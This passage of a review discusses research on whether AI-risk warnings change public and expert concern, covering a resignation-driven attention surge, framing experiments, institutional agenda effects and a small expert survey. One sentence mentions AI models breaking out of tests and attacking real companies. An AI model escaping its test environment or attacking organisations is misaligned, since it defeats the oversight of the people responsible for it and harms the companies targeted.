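Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post. They add that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the same period, which drew more attention. The news that summer had also included AI models breaking out of tests and attacking real companies, so it is unclear how much attention the resignation would have attracted by itself. The surge also doesn't show that people agreed with the posts, and some readers may have found them absurd.

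Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to only some people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people who saw stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. This is evidence against the popular objection that such warnings distract people from present problems such as discrimination.

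The objection may still be right about institutions. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make its documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. A government could spend its time and money on distant risks even if voters remained equally worried about distant risks and present harms, and an experiment on individuals can't rule that out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that describing AI as if it had a mind makes warnings more vivid, but says researchers still need to test whether this affects people's concerns.

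Greater concern doesn't necessarily lead to support for any particular policy. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI might want a pause, or might want their own country to build it first. They may also care more about other issues than about AI. In 2025, after researchers had warned about extinction for years, fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem.

Warnings might affect experts differently from the public, since many experts have already heard the arguments. Severin Field tested this in the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by randomly giving each participant one of four passages to read: a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a general warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor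 extinction. The survey had 111 participants, so each passage had at most about 28 readers on average. An experiment that small can reliably detect only a large effect, roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more, and one short passage is unlikely to move experts that far.
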